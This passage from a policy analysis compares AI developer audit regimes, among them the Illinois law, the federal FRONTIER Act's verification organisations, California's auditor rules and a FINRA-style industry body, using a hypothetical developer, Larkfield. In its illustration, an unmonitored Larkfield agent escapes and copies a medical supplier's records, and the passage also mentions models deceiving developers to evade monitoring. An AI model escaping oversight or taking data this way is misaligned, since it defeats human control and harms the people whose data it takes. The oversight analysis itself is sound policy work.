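Suppose Larkfield's framework promises extra safeguards for any model that completes at least 80 per cent of a set of hacking tasks. A new model completes 74 per cent, and Larkfield releases it without the extra safeguards. A compliance auditor confirms that Larkfield ran the test and recorded the score correctly, and that its framework did not require the safeguards. She can sign a clean report even if she thinks a model scoring 74 per cent is dangerous.

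Illinois does not require the auditor to judge adequacy, such as whether 80 per cent is a sensible threshold, whether the tasks resemble real attacks, or whether the promised safeguards would stop a capable criminal. The act calls for recommendations on how the developer can better ensure compliance, but these do not extend to whether a threshold is too high.

A compliance audit can discourage clear promises. Larkfield's promise to monitor every agent led to an embarrassing finding. If the company had promised monitoring "where appropriate", the same auditor with the same logs might have found no deviation. Larkfield could also weaken the wording of its framework after the audit, as long as it published the change and a justification within 30 days. Readers would see the change, but the next year's auditor would assess Larkfield against the weaker wording.

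Still, compliance is the more sensible place to start. Two competent auditors with the same logs should agree on how many agents ran unmonitored, but they may well disagree about how much hacking ability is too much, and there is no settled standard for deciding. Most people would also expect a government, rather than a private firm, to decide what risk is acceptable. However, readers can easily mistake a clean compliance report for a finding that the company's models are safe, especially when the company publishes its own summary of the report.

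### The two layers of the federal bill

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require both kinds of examination. Its lower layer would require an annual audit of a developer's compliance with its own framework if, over the previous three years, the developer had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The bill copies most of the Illinois wording on the report's contents but would give the auditor access to personnel and systems as well as documents.

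This audit is narrower than the Illinois one because it covers only the framework. It could still be more demanding, because the Commerce Department's Under Secretary for AI Security would set minimum requirements for frameworks by regulation. Larkfield might no longer be free to promise monitoring "where appropriate". Much would depend on the regulations, which the under secretary would have 180 days to write.

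The bill is unclear about who sees the full compliance report. Two clauses give the under secretary and the attorney general redacted copies, as in Illinois. A third requires a developer that redacts a publication to send the under secretary an unredacted copy. The most natural reading is that the under secretary gets both versions and the attorney general gets only the redacted one, but Congress should say so plainly.

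The upper layer covers developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. In addition to the annual audit, each would have to retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body licensed by the under secretary, to assess the company continuously. The IVO would judge whether the company's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate, and would cover models the company uses only internally.

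The bill treats safeguards as adequate if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of each. A model with expected benefits of $20 billion and a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe costing $5 trillion would pass, because the expected loss is $5 billion. If the chance were 1 in 200, the expected loss would be $25 billion and the model would fail. Nobody can currently tell those two probabilities apart reliably. The test also allows a more useful model to be more dangerous, which many people would accept for a medicine but might not accept when the people at risk are bystanders.

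Each IVO would propose its own benchmarks and methods when it applied for a licence. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the IVO model and campaigns for it, praises the bill for letting verifiers improve their methods instead of fixing a method in statute. That flexibility is valuable while the science is still developing, but it also means two developers could receive favourable assessments under quite different standards.

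### From assessment to referral

An IVO would report at least every six months, and more often if it thought the risks justified it. It would send each report to the developer and the under secretary at the same time, so the developer could not negotiate changes to the final version before the government saw it. The IVO would identify any deficiencies, recommend corrections and disclose any limits on its access. The lead assessor would certify that the report was accurate and omitted nothing material.

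If Larkfield were large enough to need an IVO, and both it and the under secretary received a critical report on 1 March, the following deadlines would apply:

1. By 15 March, Larkfield tells the IVO in writing what it has done or intends to do about the recommendations.
2. Within seven days of receiving that answer, so by 22 March at the latest, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether the response is adequate.
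3. By 31 March, Larkfield sends the under secretary a summary of the main findings, including that opinion, with a copy of its framework. It also publishes a redacted version of the assessment.

The second step is the most useful, because a company can answer almost any criticism with a plan. The IVO that made the criticism must give its view of the plan, and the government sees that view within a month.

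New information could trigger a report between the regular ones. If the IVO decides that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, perhaps because the model is better at hacking than it appeared in tests, the IVO has seven days to tell both the company and the under secretary. The under secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example to check whether Larkfield had carried out its plan.

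Under the bill, an IVO that finds a model's safeguards inadequate in a way that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, so that the secretary can consider an emergency order. The bill defines that phrase as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties or enormous damage. Under a literal reading, a risk could be "present" long before any disaster is close, so an IVO might refer cases that most people would not call imminent. Or it might follow the ordinary meaning of "imminent" and wait.

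Below that threshold, the bill penalises a developer that fails to answer an assessment, but it lists no penalty for failing to make the corrections that the IVO recommended. Larkfield could describe a weak plan, receive an opinion that the plan was inadequate, forward that opinion to Washington on time and carry on as before. The bill requires the under secretary to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, so regulations might add a duty to correct. Fathom wants the government to be able to push companies to close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. Fathom has an interest in the success of IVOs, but the text of the bill supports it on this point.

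The upper layer is much clearer than Illinois law about who has access to the audit documents. The under secretary receives the full assessment automatically, and both she and the attorney general can demand the supporting material. Federal freedom of information law would not apply to these documents. If an official thinks a company has redacted too much from the public version, the under secretary has 30 days to review the redactions and may read the original to do so.

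| | Illinois audit | FRONTIER Act compliance audit | FRONTIER Act IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status, December 2026 | Enacted; duty begins 1 January 2028 | Proposed | Proposed |
| Question | Did the developer comply with section 10 and its own framework? | Did the developer comply with its own framework? | Are the framework and safeguards adequate? |
| Frequency | Yearly | Yearly | At least every six months |
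| What the government receives | Redacted report | Redacted report, and probably a full copy for the under secretary | Full report |
| What the public receives | Summary and redacted report | Summary and redacted report | Summary and redacted report |

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for comparing how rigorous audits are. The lowest is an audit of a system over a limited period, and the highest is continuous verification that should hold up even against deception. An Illinois audit would probably belong towards the lower end, because it happens once a year and the developer can restrict what the auditor copies. An IVO would come closer to continuous verification, but the bill does not explicitly require it to look for falsified records, so a determined company might deceive it for some time.

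### Where the bill stands

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. They then divided the draft among several House committees, and the safety provisions went to Energy and Commerce. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a full House vote on a combined bill in December. Representative Sam Liccardo, also a Democrat, said that third-party auditing already had support from both large developers and safety advocates.

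The November elections then gave Democrats majorities in both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is now rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. The new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Such audits could help with the problem of definitions in ARI's proposed quarterly figures, since an outsider could check what the company counts as autonomous work.

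The rewrite also affects whether the Illinois audits will happen. The July bill would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in several areas, including audits, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* of that version from Rep. Lori Trahan's office listed SB 315 among the laws it was aimed at. On 19 November Trahan released a new summary under which more protective state laws would survive, but her office had not released the full text by 29 November, as Broadband Breakfast reported. Bills lapse if they have not passed by the end of a Congress, so unless this one passes very quickly, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in January 2027.

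### The White House accord

For now, the main federal commitment to outside audits is the voluntary White House accord of September 2026. Each signatory's external auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, and the accord does not require anyone to report to the government.

This is weaker than the Illinois law in most respects, but directors are a sensible audience for an audit. They can question a chief executive about an unmonitored cluster the same week and replace her if her answers are poor. Illinois requires a company to share employees' anonymous safety complaints with its officers and directors every quarter, but it doesn't require the company to share the audit report with them. Larkfield's management could therefore publish the redacted version on time without ever showing the board the full one.

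Directors also have reasons to keep bad news quiet. If Larkfield's auditor told the board committee about the cluster just before a profitable release, the committee could accept the risk, and the accord would not require anyone to tell an official.

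## Who audits the developers, and who checks the auditors?

An AI developer chooses its own auditor under Illinois law, the FRONTIER Act and the White House accord. American companies have also long chosen and paid their financial auditors, but Congress has added safeguards after scandals. Independent directors now hire the auditor, the auditor may not sell certain other services to the same client, and a public board inspects audit firms. AI auditing has few of these protections so far. California will apply some conflict-of-interest rules from 2029, but no American state has set up regular inspections of AI auditors' work.

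### Why the choice of auditor matters

Suppose Larkfield's auditor works for a firm that earns $10 million a year, $6 million of it from Larkfield. If she reports the unmonitored agents and Larkfield replaces the firm, it loses 60 per cent of its income. She knows this without Larkfield having to threaten her. Larkfield can also choose a firm known for lenient reports, or agree a scope that leaves out the research cluster.

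The White House accord does little to prevent this. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could therefore help design a developer's controls and then assess them. Desai's company sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules on who may do assessments, but the accord does leave these points undefined.

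The best evidence on whether payment changes what auditors report comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where polluting plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the state regulator on 473 plants. For one group of plants, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had a second team repeat some of the readings. In the second year, these auditors also earned more for accurate readings. They were 80 per cent less likely than auditors under the usual system to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants in their group then cut their pollution.

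The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. Chimney emissions are also easier to check than most statements about a developer's management, because a second team can measure them again the following week. Still, auditors with similar training gave very different answers once the factory stopped choosing and paying them.

### What American company auditors must do

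In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Disputing the accounts would have put both fees at risk. Enron collapsed the next year, and Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002.

Under the act, listed companies still pay for their audits, but a committee of independent directors, rather than managers, appoints the audit firm, sets its pay and oversees its work. The firm cannot also keep the client's books, design its financial software or run its internal audit. The partner in charge must hand over to someone else after five years. If a member of the audit team becomes the client's chief executive or finance chief, the firm generally cannot audit that company for a year.

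These rules help, but the committee still spends the company's money and its members still answer to shareholders. This is fairly sensible for financial accounts, since shareholders are the people false accounts hurt. But a dangerous AI model mostly puts outsiders at risk, and directors have less reason to look for bad news on their behalf.

Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act gives the auditor a route past the company. An auditor who finds signs of an illegal act must normally tell management and make sure that the audit committee knows. If the act has a material effect on the accounts, the company has not taken proper steps to deal with it, and the auditor expects this to force her to change her standard opinion or resign, she must report to the full board. The following deadlines then apply:

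1. The auditor reports to the board on Monday.
2. By Tuesday the board must notify the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the securities markets, and give the auditor a copy of the notice.
3. If she has no copy by the end of Tuesday, she must send the SEC her own report by Wednesday, whether or not she resigns.

The board has a strong reason to tell the SEC itself, because staying silent delays the report by only a day. Auditors rarely reach this stage. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, counted 29 reports to the SEC under section 10A from 1996 to 2003, a period that included several of the largest accounting frauds in American history. Some boards may have fixed problems because they feared such a report, but nobody can count those cases. Some auditors probably avoided conclusions that would have obliged them to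 report a client.

An auditor in Illinois will have no comparable duty to contact the state. If she finds the unmonitored agents and Larkfield refuses to fix the problem, she records that in her report, which Larkfield redacts before sending it on. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour referral is closer to section 10A, but it would apply only after an IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk. A useful version of section 10A for AI would have a lower threshold, such as a serious breach of the safety framework that managers have known about for a month and not fixed.

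### Inspecting the auditors

Sarbanes-Oxley also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that registers, inspects and disciplines the auditors of public companies. The SEC appoints its members and approves its budget and rules. Its money comes mainly from a fee on public companies, so audit firms do not pay their inspectors directly.

Every year the PCAOB inspects audit firms with more than 100 public clients, and it inspects most others at least once every three years. Its inspectors pick some of a firm's audits, usually the riskier ones, then read the working papers and question the staff to judge whether the auditor had enough evidence to sign. They found too little evidence in 46 per cent of the audits they examined in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024. These figures overstate the failure rate across all audits because inspectors favour riskier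 ones. The accounts may also be correct even when the auditor had too little evidence.

Each inspection report has two parts. Part I is public and describes the individual audits that fell short, without naming the clients. For example, it might describe an audit in which the team never tested whether a client's sales were real. Part II contains criticisms of the firm's quality control, meaning how it trains, supervises and checks its auditors. One such criticism might be that partners across the firm accept managers' explanations too easily.

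Sarbanes-Oxley keeps the quality-control criticisms confidential if the firm deals with them to the board's satisfaction within 12 months of receiving its report. The firm must also send in its evidence by then. Otherwise, the board publishes the criticisms, though the firm can first ask the SEC to review an unfavourable decision.

The firm can keep the criticisms private by fixing the problems, and the regulator doesn't need to prove a violation or calculate a fine. The threat of publication works because an audit firm's business depends on its reputation. In October 2011 the PCAOB published such criticisms of one of the four largest firms for the first time, from its 2008 report on Deloitte. One criticism was that Deloitte's staff did not challenge clients' managers enough.

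The process can also be slow. In the Deloitte case, more than three years passed between the report and its publication. Clients' audit committees do not receive the confidential part unless the firm chooses to share it, so they may hire a firm without knowing its weaknesses. The board judges whether the firm has made a serious effort to correct a problem, and a firm can make that effort without its later audits improving.

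Research on the inspections is mostly favourable. Some countries barred American inspectors for years, so *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) could compare auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. Auditors the PCAOB could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report material weaknesses in its financial controls. *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) found that more than 600 small firms stopped auditing public companies between 2001 and 2008. These firms tended to be of lower quality, and their former clients got more warnings from the next auditor. On the two-part report, *PCAOB Quality Control Inspection Reports and Auditor Reputation* (Nagy, 2014) found that smaller firms lost market share after the board published its criticisms of them.

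None of these studies measures audit quality directly. A warning that a company may fail is a sign of a sceptical auditor, but the warning can be wrong. Countries that barred inspectors also differed from the rest in other ways. The exits matter for AI too, because few firms have the skill to audit it, whereas accounting could lose 600 weak firms and still have plenty left.

Inspectors can be compromised as well. Between 2015 and 2017, staff at KPMG, another of the four largest firms, obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. Former PCAOB employees who had joined KPMG were central to the scheme, and the firm used the lists to re-review those audits before inspectors arrived. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle with the SEC, which had also found that its staff cheated on training exams. An AI inspectorate would be at least as vulnerable, since the developers,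 the audit firms and the government all want to hire the same few hundred people.

AI proposals have used the PCAOB as a model, but its own position has weakened. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have closed it and moved its work to the SEC, but the provision broke the Senate's budget rules. The SEC forced out the board's chair that July and named a new chair and three other new members in January 2026.

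### California and Virginia

California has passed two laws on AI auditors. One of them, SB 813, signed on 9 September 2026, covers auditors with special expertise, called independent verification organizations (IVOs). According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them. The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical staff and manages its conflicts of interest. Working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies will advise on the standards.

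An IVO may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but the fee cannot depend on the result. The usual conflict of interest remains, because Larkfield could pay in full for a critical report and then hire another IVO. Each IVO must report yearly to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on relevant changes in its funding.

This is much stricter than an earlier version. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* describes a 2025 text under which a private certifier would have audited its own independence from the industry, including its board and funding.

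AB 1405 covers a wider group. From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or carries out an audit of AI controls needed for compliance with state law must first register with the same agency, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors must keep the evidence behind their findings for ten years and cannot audit a system they helped to build. Someone who worked for the developer on the subject of the audit must wait 12 months before joining the audit team, and auditors cannot negotiate for a job with the developer while auditing it.

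Earlier versions would also have barred auditors from joining the developer for 12 months after an audit, but legislators dropped that rule, so Larkfield's auditor could apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends. The final law lets the agency add further professional standards, so it could restore the waiting period by regulation.

To register, an auditor gives the agency her name, certifications and methods. The agency publishes them with a statement that the state does not endorse her, so registration is not a licence in the usual sense. The agency may investigate when it receives a complaint, and may remove an auditor from the register after giving her a chance to correct the problem, but it has no duty to inspect auditors' work. This is a serious weakness because the people best placed to complain about a lenient audit are the developer, which benefits from it, and the auditor's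 own staff, though the law does protect staff who report their employer.

Licensed accountants can satisfy many of the rules by following their profession's standards, and the state's accountancy board handles complaints against them. The standards have well-developed provisions on independence, but they were written for financial audits, and an accountant may know little about testing whether a model can hack a bank.

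Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor, and SB 53 doesn't either. California will therefore be regulating voluntary audits of frontier developers. An audit under Illinois law probably falls outside the registry, because "state law" in a California statute normally means California law.

Virginia's HB 797 only requires a state commission to study whether a framework for IVOs is feasible and what it would cost, according to the enacted text in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026). The commission must look at licensing only if it recommends a framework. Its report was due on 1 November 2026. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* overstates this mandate, saying that the bill directed the commission to recommend legislation to license IVOs.

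A February draft of the bill, the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 797* (2026), would have added IVOs to the state code under Virginia's information technology agency. Delegate Cliff Hayes, the bill's sponsor, turned it into a study because a presidential order threatened broadband funding for states that regulate AI, including $1.48 billion for Virginia, according to Radio IQ's *Trump EO impacts new artificial intelligence laws in Virginia* (2026). By October Hayes was promising AI legislation in 2027, but the subjects he listed in Radio IQ's *Delegate* (2026) were chatbots, children's safety and privacy.

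### Licences, fee pools and assigned auditors

The FRONTIER Act would go further than either state by requiring IVOs to hold a federal licence. The Commerce Department would set minimum technical qualifications and standards of independence from the client, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill. An IVO could subcontract specialist work but would remain responsible for all of it. The GAO would report to Congress every year on the market for IVOs and their independence from the AI industry, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

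Developers would still pick their own IVOs. Fathom sees competition between IVOs as a strength, since the government can revoke the licence of one whose work fails. But if the developer is the customer, it has a reason to avoid IVOs with stricter methods, and only a regulator that actually revokes licences can change that. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight starts too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification.

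OpenAI supports the bill's requirement for independent audits, though not the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Support from the companies that would be audited makes a law easier to pass, but it is also a reason to examine the rules on who picks the auditor.

ARI has the most complete answer to the conflict of interest. Its blueprint starts with only government examiners, because no healthy market of IVOs exists yet. Once the government certifies that there are enough competent IVOs for a type of risk, such as hacking, each developer would choose one to work alongside the government. Later, the developer would choose one IVO and the government would assign another. The government would always do a share of the examinations, and it alone would judge whether a framework is adequate.

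Suppose Larkfield's chosen IVO finds that monitoring covers all agents, while the assigned IVO finds that it covers four in five. Under the blueprint, a marked difference like this leads to a review, and possibly a special examination of Larkfield. An IVO that acted in bad faith could lose its accreditation. Larkfield's chosen IVO therefore has to worry about what the other will find, as auditors in Gujarat had to worry about the second team.

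ARI adds four protections against financial pressure:

- developers pay their fees into a fund run by the regulator, which pays the IVOs;
- no IVO may get more than a set share of its revenue from one developer;
- IVOs and government examination teams rotate periodically;
- staff face limits on moving between examiners and developers.

The fund prevents a developer from withholding payment, but an IVO that the developer selects still has a conflict of interest, because it loses the fee if it loses the client. Assigning IVOs to developers removes that conflict. If five developers are covered and an IVO works only for them, at least one must provide 20 per cent or more of its income, so a 10 per cent cap on revenue from any one developer would force the IVO to find other business. ARI does not set a figure for the cap but says it should fit the size of the market.

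Rotation also has drawbacks. A new team needs months to learn how a developer's systems work, and with three or four capable IVOs, there may be few to rotate to. The blueprint also proposes that the regulator inspect IVOs' work, following the PCAOB's model. I think these inspections matter more than any of the other safeguards, and Congress should not trade them away for any of the others.

| Scheme | Status, December 2026 | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who licenses | Who inspects the auditor's work |
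|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US public company audits | In force | Company's audit committee | Company | States license accountants; PCAOB registers firms | PCAOB |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; audits from 2028 | Developer | Developer | Nobody | Nobody |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Enacted; criteria due by 2028, registry by 2029 | Developer, if it wants an audit | Developer | State designates IVOs and registers auditors | State may investigate complaints |
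| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted as a study | Not settled | Not settled | Possible state licence | Not settled |
| FRONTIER Act IVOs | Proposed | Developer | Developer | Commerce Department | Commerce Department oversees IVOs; GAO reviews the market |
| ARI blueprint | Proposed | Government at first; later developer and government choose one each | Developer, through a fund | Government | Government |

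### An industry body modelled on FINRA

Other proposals would give the work to a single body funded by the industry. The model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision. Brokers must belong to it. Thomas proposed an AI version in April 2026. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) recounts that Google adopted the structure in June and that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for such a body in July. Days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

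Such a body would do more than an auditor, because it would write detailed safety rules as well as check compliance. In Thomas's design, its own staff would examine developers and test their models, including those used only internally. A developer could appeal a decision to the board, then to a federal agency, then to the courts. Each rule would need the agency's approval, and the agency could write one itself if the body failed to act.

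The case for this arrangement rests largely on money and speed. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer earns about $1 million a year, which is more than Congress lets civil servants earn but which an industry body could pay. He also argues that the body's board would be safer from political pressure, now that the president can remove the heads of independent agencies at will.

One objection is that the industry would control its own regulator. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare industry funding with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the sellers of bonds paid the agencies that rated them. FINRA keeps a majority of public members on its board, currently 12 to 10 by Thomas's count. Nguyen and colleagues reply that such members can develop conflicts of interest over time and drift away from the public's priorities.

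Thomas would require new independent members to win majorities among both the industry's representatives and the sitting independents. That should keep out obvious partisans of either side, but it also gives developers a veto over anyone they find too strict. He would fund the body through a levy on companies that sell computing power. They would pass the cost on to all their customers, so no single developer could threaten to withhold money. But Google both sells computing power and trains frontier models, which weakens this protection.

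Nguyen and colleagues would split the work instead. Only funders outside the industry would pay for writing the safety specifications, while developers would pay for shared testing tools. Organisations with a record of public-interest work would carry out the evaluations. Developers would commit funding and model access together for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either. They also warn that a body with early access to every company's models would become a prime target for foreign spies, a problem FINRA has never had.

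Large developers could also use such a body against smaller ones by supporting rules that only large developers can afford. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, warned of these "regulatory moats" in a September paper, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Thomas accepts that established firms would want to draw the membership boundary in their own favour, and proposes that the federal agency draw it instead.

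He concedes that Congress could in theory give a government regulator the same pay, funding and speed, but says it never has. That point about Congress is fair, but it is a weaker argument for letting an industry body examine its members, since the government could pay independent examiners from a levy without giving developers seats on the board.

### What internal audit adds

All of these auditors come from outside the developer, often once a year. An internal auditor works for the developer but reports to its board rather than to the managers whose work she examines. Most large listed companies and banks have internal auditors. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, found little evidence that outside assurance of frontier developers went beyond technical claims about models and security to cover how the companies are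 run.

Audits of AI developers can be done at three levels. Model-level audits check whether tests and safeguards work. They give the most direct evidence of danger, but their findings go out of date fastest because models and attack methods change. System-level audits cover the surrounding controls, such as monitoring and the protection of model weights. Governance-level audits examine who can stop a release and whether warnings reach the board. Their findings stay valid longest because these arrangements change slowly.

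Larkfield's unmonitored cluster was a system-level failure. An internal auditor with access to the list of running agents could have found it in March, without advanced knowledge of AI, by comparing that list with the list of monitored agents and asking about the difference. The outside auditor did this in November, after an agent had escaped.

Gomez and colleagues favour combining an internal head of audit with outside specialists. The permanent staff can see the most sensitive material, while outsiders bring skills and some distance from the company. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that real independence is hard to keep in a fast-moving company led by its founder. An internal auditor's salary, bonus and shares all come from the developer, so her conflict of interest is worse than an outside firm's.

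Internal audit is therefore most useful as evidence for someone else. An outside auditor can read the internal reports, check a sample and see which problems managers left open. The EU Code of Practice requires signatories to make the board or an equivalent body responsible for assurance about their risk management, but it doesn't require them to set up an internal audit department.

### Should people be able to sue the auditor?

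Liability gives an auditor a reason to be careful even when nobody inspects her. Investors and clients can sometimes sue the auditors of American companies, though courts have long limited claims by outsiders who relied on a careless report. Section 10A protects an auditor from private lawsuits over what she says in her report to the SEC, which makes sense because fear of a lawsuit would discourage her from sending it.

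Supporters of liability for AI auditors argue that a firm with nothing to lose will approve anything. Others worry that no sensible firm will enter the market if one missed flaw could bankrupt it. Under ARI's proposed compromise, IVOs could have limited protection from liability while government examiners check the same things, partly to help the market get started. The protection would shrink once the public relies mainly on IVOs. ARI particularly opposes a market of IVOs that are immune from liability for their own negligence.

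This seems the right order, but liability is a limited deterrent for catastrophic risks. An IVO with $30 million in assets and $70 million of insurance can pay out at most $100 million. If a model it approved causes $1 billion in damage, victims can recover no more than a tenth of that from the IVO, which has no financial reason to care whether the damage is $1 billion or $50 billion. Insurers might demand better work before selling a policy, but they have few past losses to help them set a price. Losing its licence may be a more credible threat to an IVO than a judgment it couldn't pay in full.

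Another dispute is whether a good audit should protect the developer in court. According to Fathom (2026), Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot in May 2026 that gives companies evidentiary support if they are sued over products that passed verification. California's SB 813 makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case about harm. ARI would give developers no immunity or presumption in their favour, whatever the examiner found.

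A legal benefit encourages companies to volunteer for audits, but it also makes a favourable report more valuable and so increases the pressure on the auditor to write one. California's wording handles this better than a full shield would. If Larkfield presented a clean audit after its agent copied the medical supplier's records, the supplier's lawyers could still ask who chose the auditor, what she was paid and whether she had examined the research cluster.

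## What can a regulator do about a bad, false or missing report?

A regulator's options depend on whether the developer sent no report, sent a false one, truthfully admitted breaking its own commitments, or truthfully described a danger that breaks no rule. American state attorneys general can seek penalties in the first three cases, usually up to $1 million or $3 million per violation, but the state AI safety laws give them no power over a danger that breaks no rule. The European Commission can act in all four cases. It can demand documents, test the model, restrict its sale and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

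| What went wrong | California (in force) | New York and Illinois (from 1 January 2027) | EU AI Act (in force) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No report | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Demand for the information, fine |
| False report | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Fine |
| Truthful report of a broken commitment | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation; in Illinois from 2028 | Order to comply, and a fine if the company also broke the Act |
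| Truthful report of a danger that breaks no rule | No power | No power | Test of the model, order to reduce the risk or restrict sale |

### State penalties and who can seek them

Under the penalty section of SB 53, the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large developer owes up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own safety framework. The amount depends on the severity of the violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois law penalise developers on the same four grounds. Both raise the limit to $3 million for each violation after the first, and Illinois also penalises a developer that skips its annual audit.

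Legislators had considered much larger penalties. A California Legislature analysis of SB 53 records that the bill's maximum penalty was once $10 million. New York's original maximums were $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

The three penalty sections apply only to large developers. A company with $500 million or less in revenue that trains a frontier model must still publish transparency reports, report critical safety incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, but these sections set no penalty if it fails to do so.

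The officials who receive a report often can't sue over it. California's law does not clearly let the Office of Emergency Services share internal-use summaries, so an official who spotted a false one might hesitate to show it to the attorney general, the only person who could act on it. New York's law avoids this problem. In Illinois, the attorney general receives incident reports directly, but not the summaries.

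### No report

An official can easily notice a missing quarterly summary if she has a list of the companies that must file one. New York and Illinois will get that list from their registration rules. California has no register, so its Office of Emergency Services has to work out which companies have passed the computing and revenue thresholds.

The agencies can also impose a small penalty themselves when a large developer fails to register. Under the enrolled text from the Illinois General Assembly, the state's emergency agency can hold a hearing and charge an unregistered large developer $1,000 a day, or $365,000 over a year, without going through the attorney general. New York gives its office a similar power.

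A missing incident report is much harder to notice, because officials do not know that anything happened. It may not be a violation either. Larkfield may have done more than state law required when it reported in August that an agent had copied a medical supplier's records. Under the state definitions, a loss of control is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring can also count, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, but Larkfield's agent ran on a cluster with no monitoring.

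According to Kodama and Chen, signatories to the EU Code of Practice must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and serious harm to property within 15 days, even if nobody is hurt. The FRONTIER Act would require a report within 72 hours of any loss of control.

### A false report

All three state laws ban materially false statements, and their good-faith exception applies only if the statement was also reasonable. Larkfield's compliance director may have sincerely believed in March that monitoring covered every agent, but if she never asked for a list of running agents, an attorney general could argue that her belief was unreasonable. This gives compliance directors a reason to check before they sign. The laws do not specify whose good faith counts when the manager of the research group knew the truth and the director who signed did not. If the head of safety had also learned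 about the monitoring gap in April, the June statement would be much harder to defend than the March one.

A prosecutor still has to find out that a confidential statement is false, and since few outsiders will ever read it, the most likely source is an employee. The whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 cover staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents, but Kodama and Chen point out that an older state law protects every California employee who reports a suspected violation of any statute. An engineer in Larkfield's research group could rely on that law even if safety was not part of her job.

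The penalty section of the Illinois law applies to developers but not to the auditors they hire. If an auditor signed a clean report without opening the server logs, the attorney general would have to seek a remedy under other law, such as fraud law.

The version of the FRONTIER Act that the U.S. House of Representatives received in July is narrower on false statements than the state laws. Its general ban covers only knowingly inaccurate statements in a developer's public transparency reports. A separate clause covers material misrepresentations and omissions in the reports that the largest developers must send the under secretary after each assessment. Neither provision would cover a false confidential summary, although knowingly lying to a government agency is already a federal crime, punishable by up to five years in prison.

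### A truthful report of a broken commitment

If Larkfield had admitted in its June summary that a fifth of its agents were running without monitoring, the statement would have been true, but it would also have been written evidence that the company had broken its framework. Breaking the framework is itself a violation, for which California's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million.

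She might prefer to make Larkfield install the software. The state AI laws provide for penalties but give no express power to order a developer to keep its promises. They leave existing remedies in place, however, so an attorney general could try an older statute. California's unfair competition law lets courts stop unlawful business practices, and New York's attorney general can seek orders against repeated illegal acts. It is uncertain how a court would apply those laws to an AI safety framework. The FRONTIER Act would remove that uncertainty for federal law by letting the US attorney general seek an injunction as well as a penalty.

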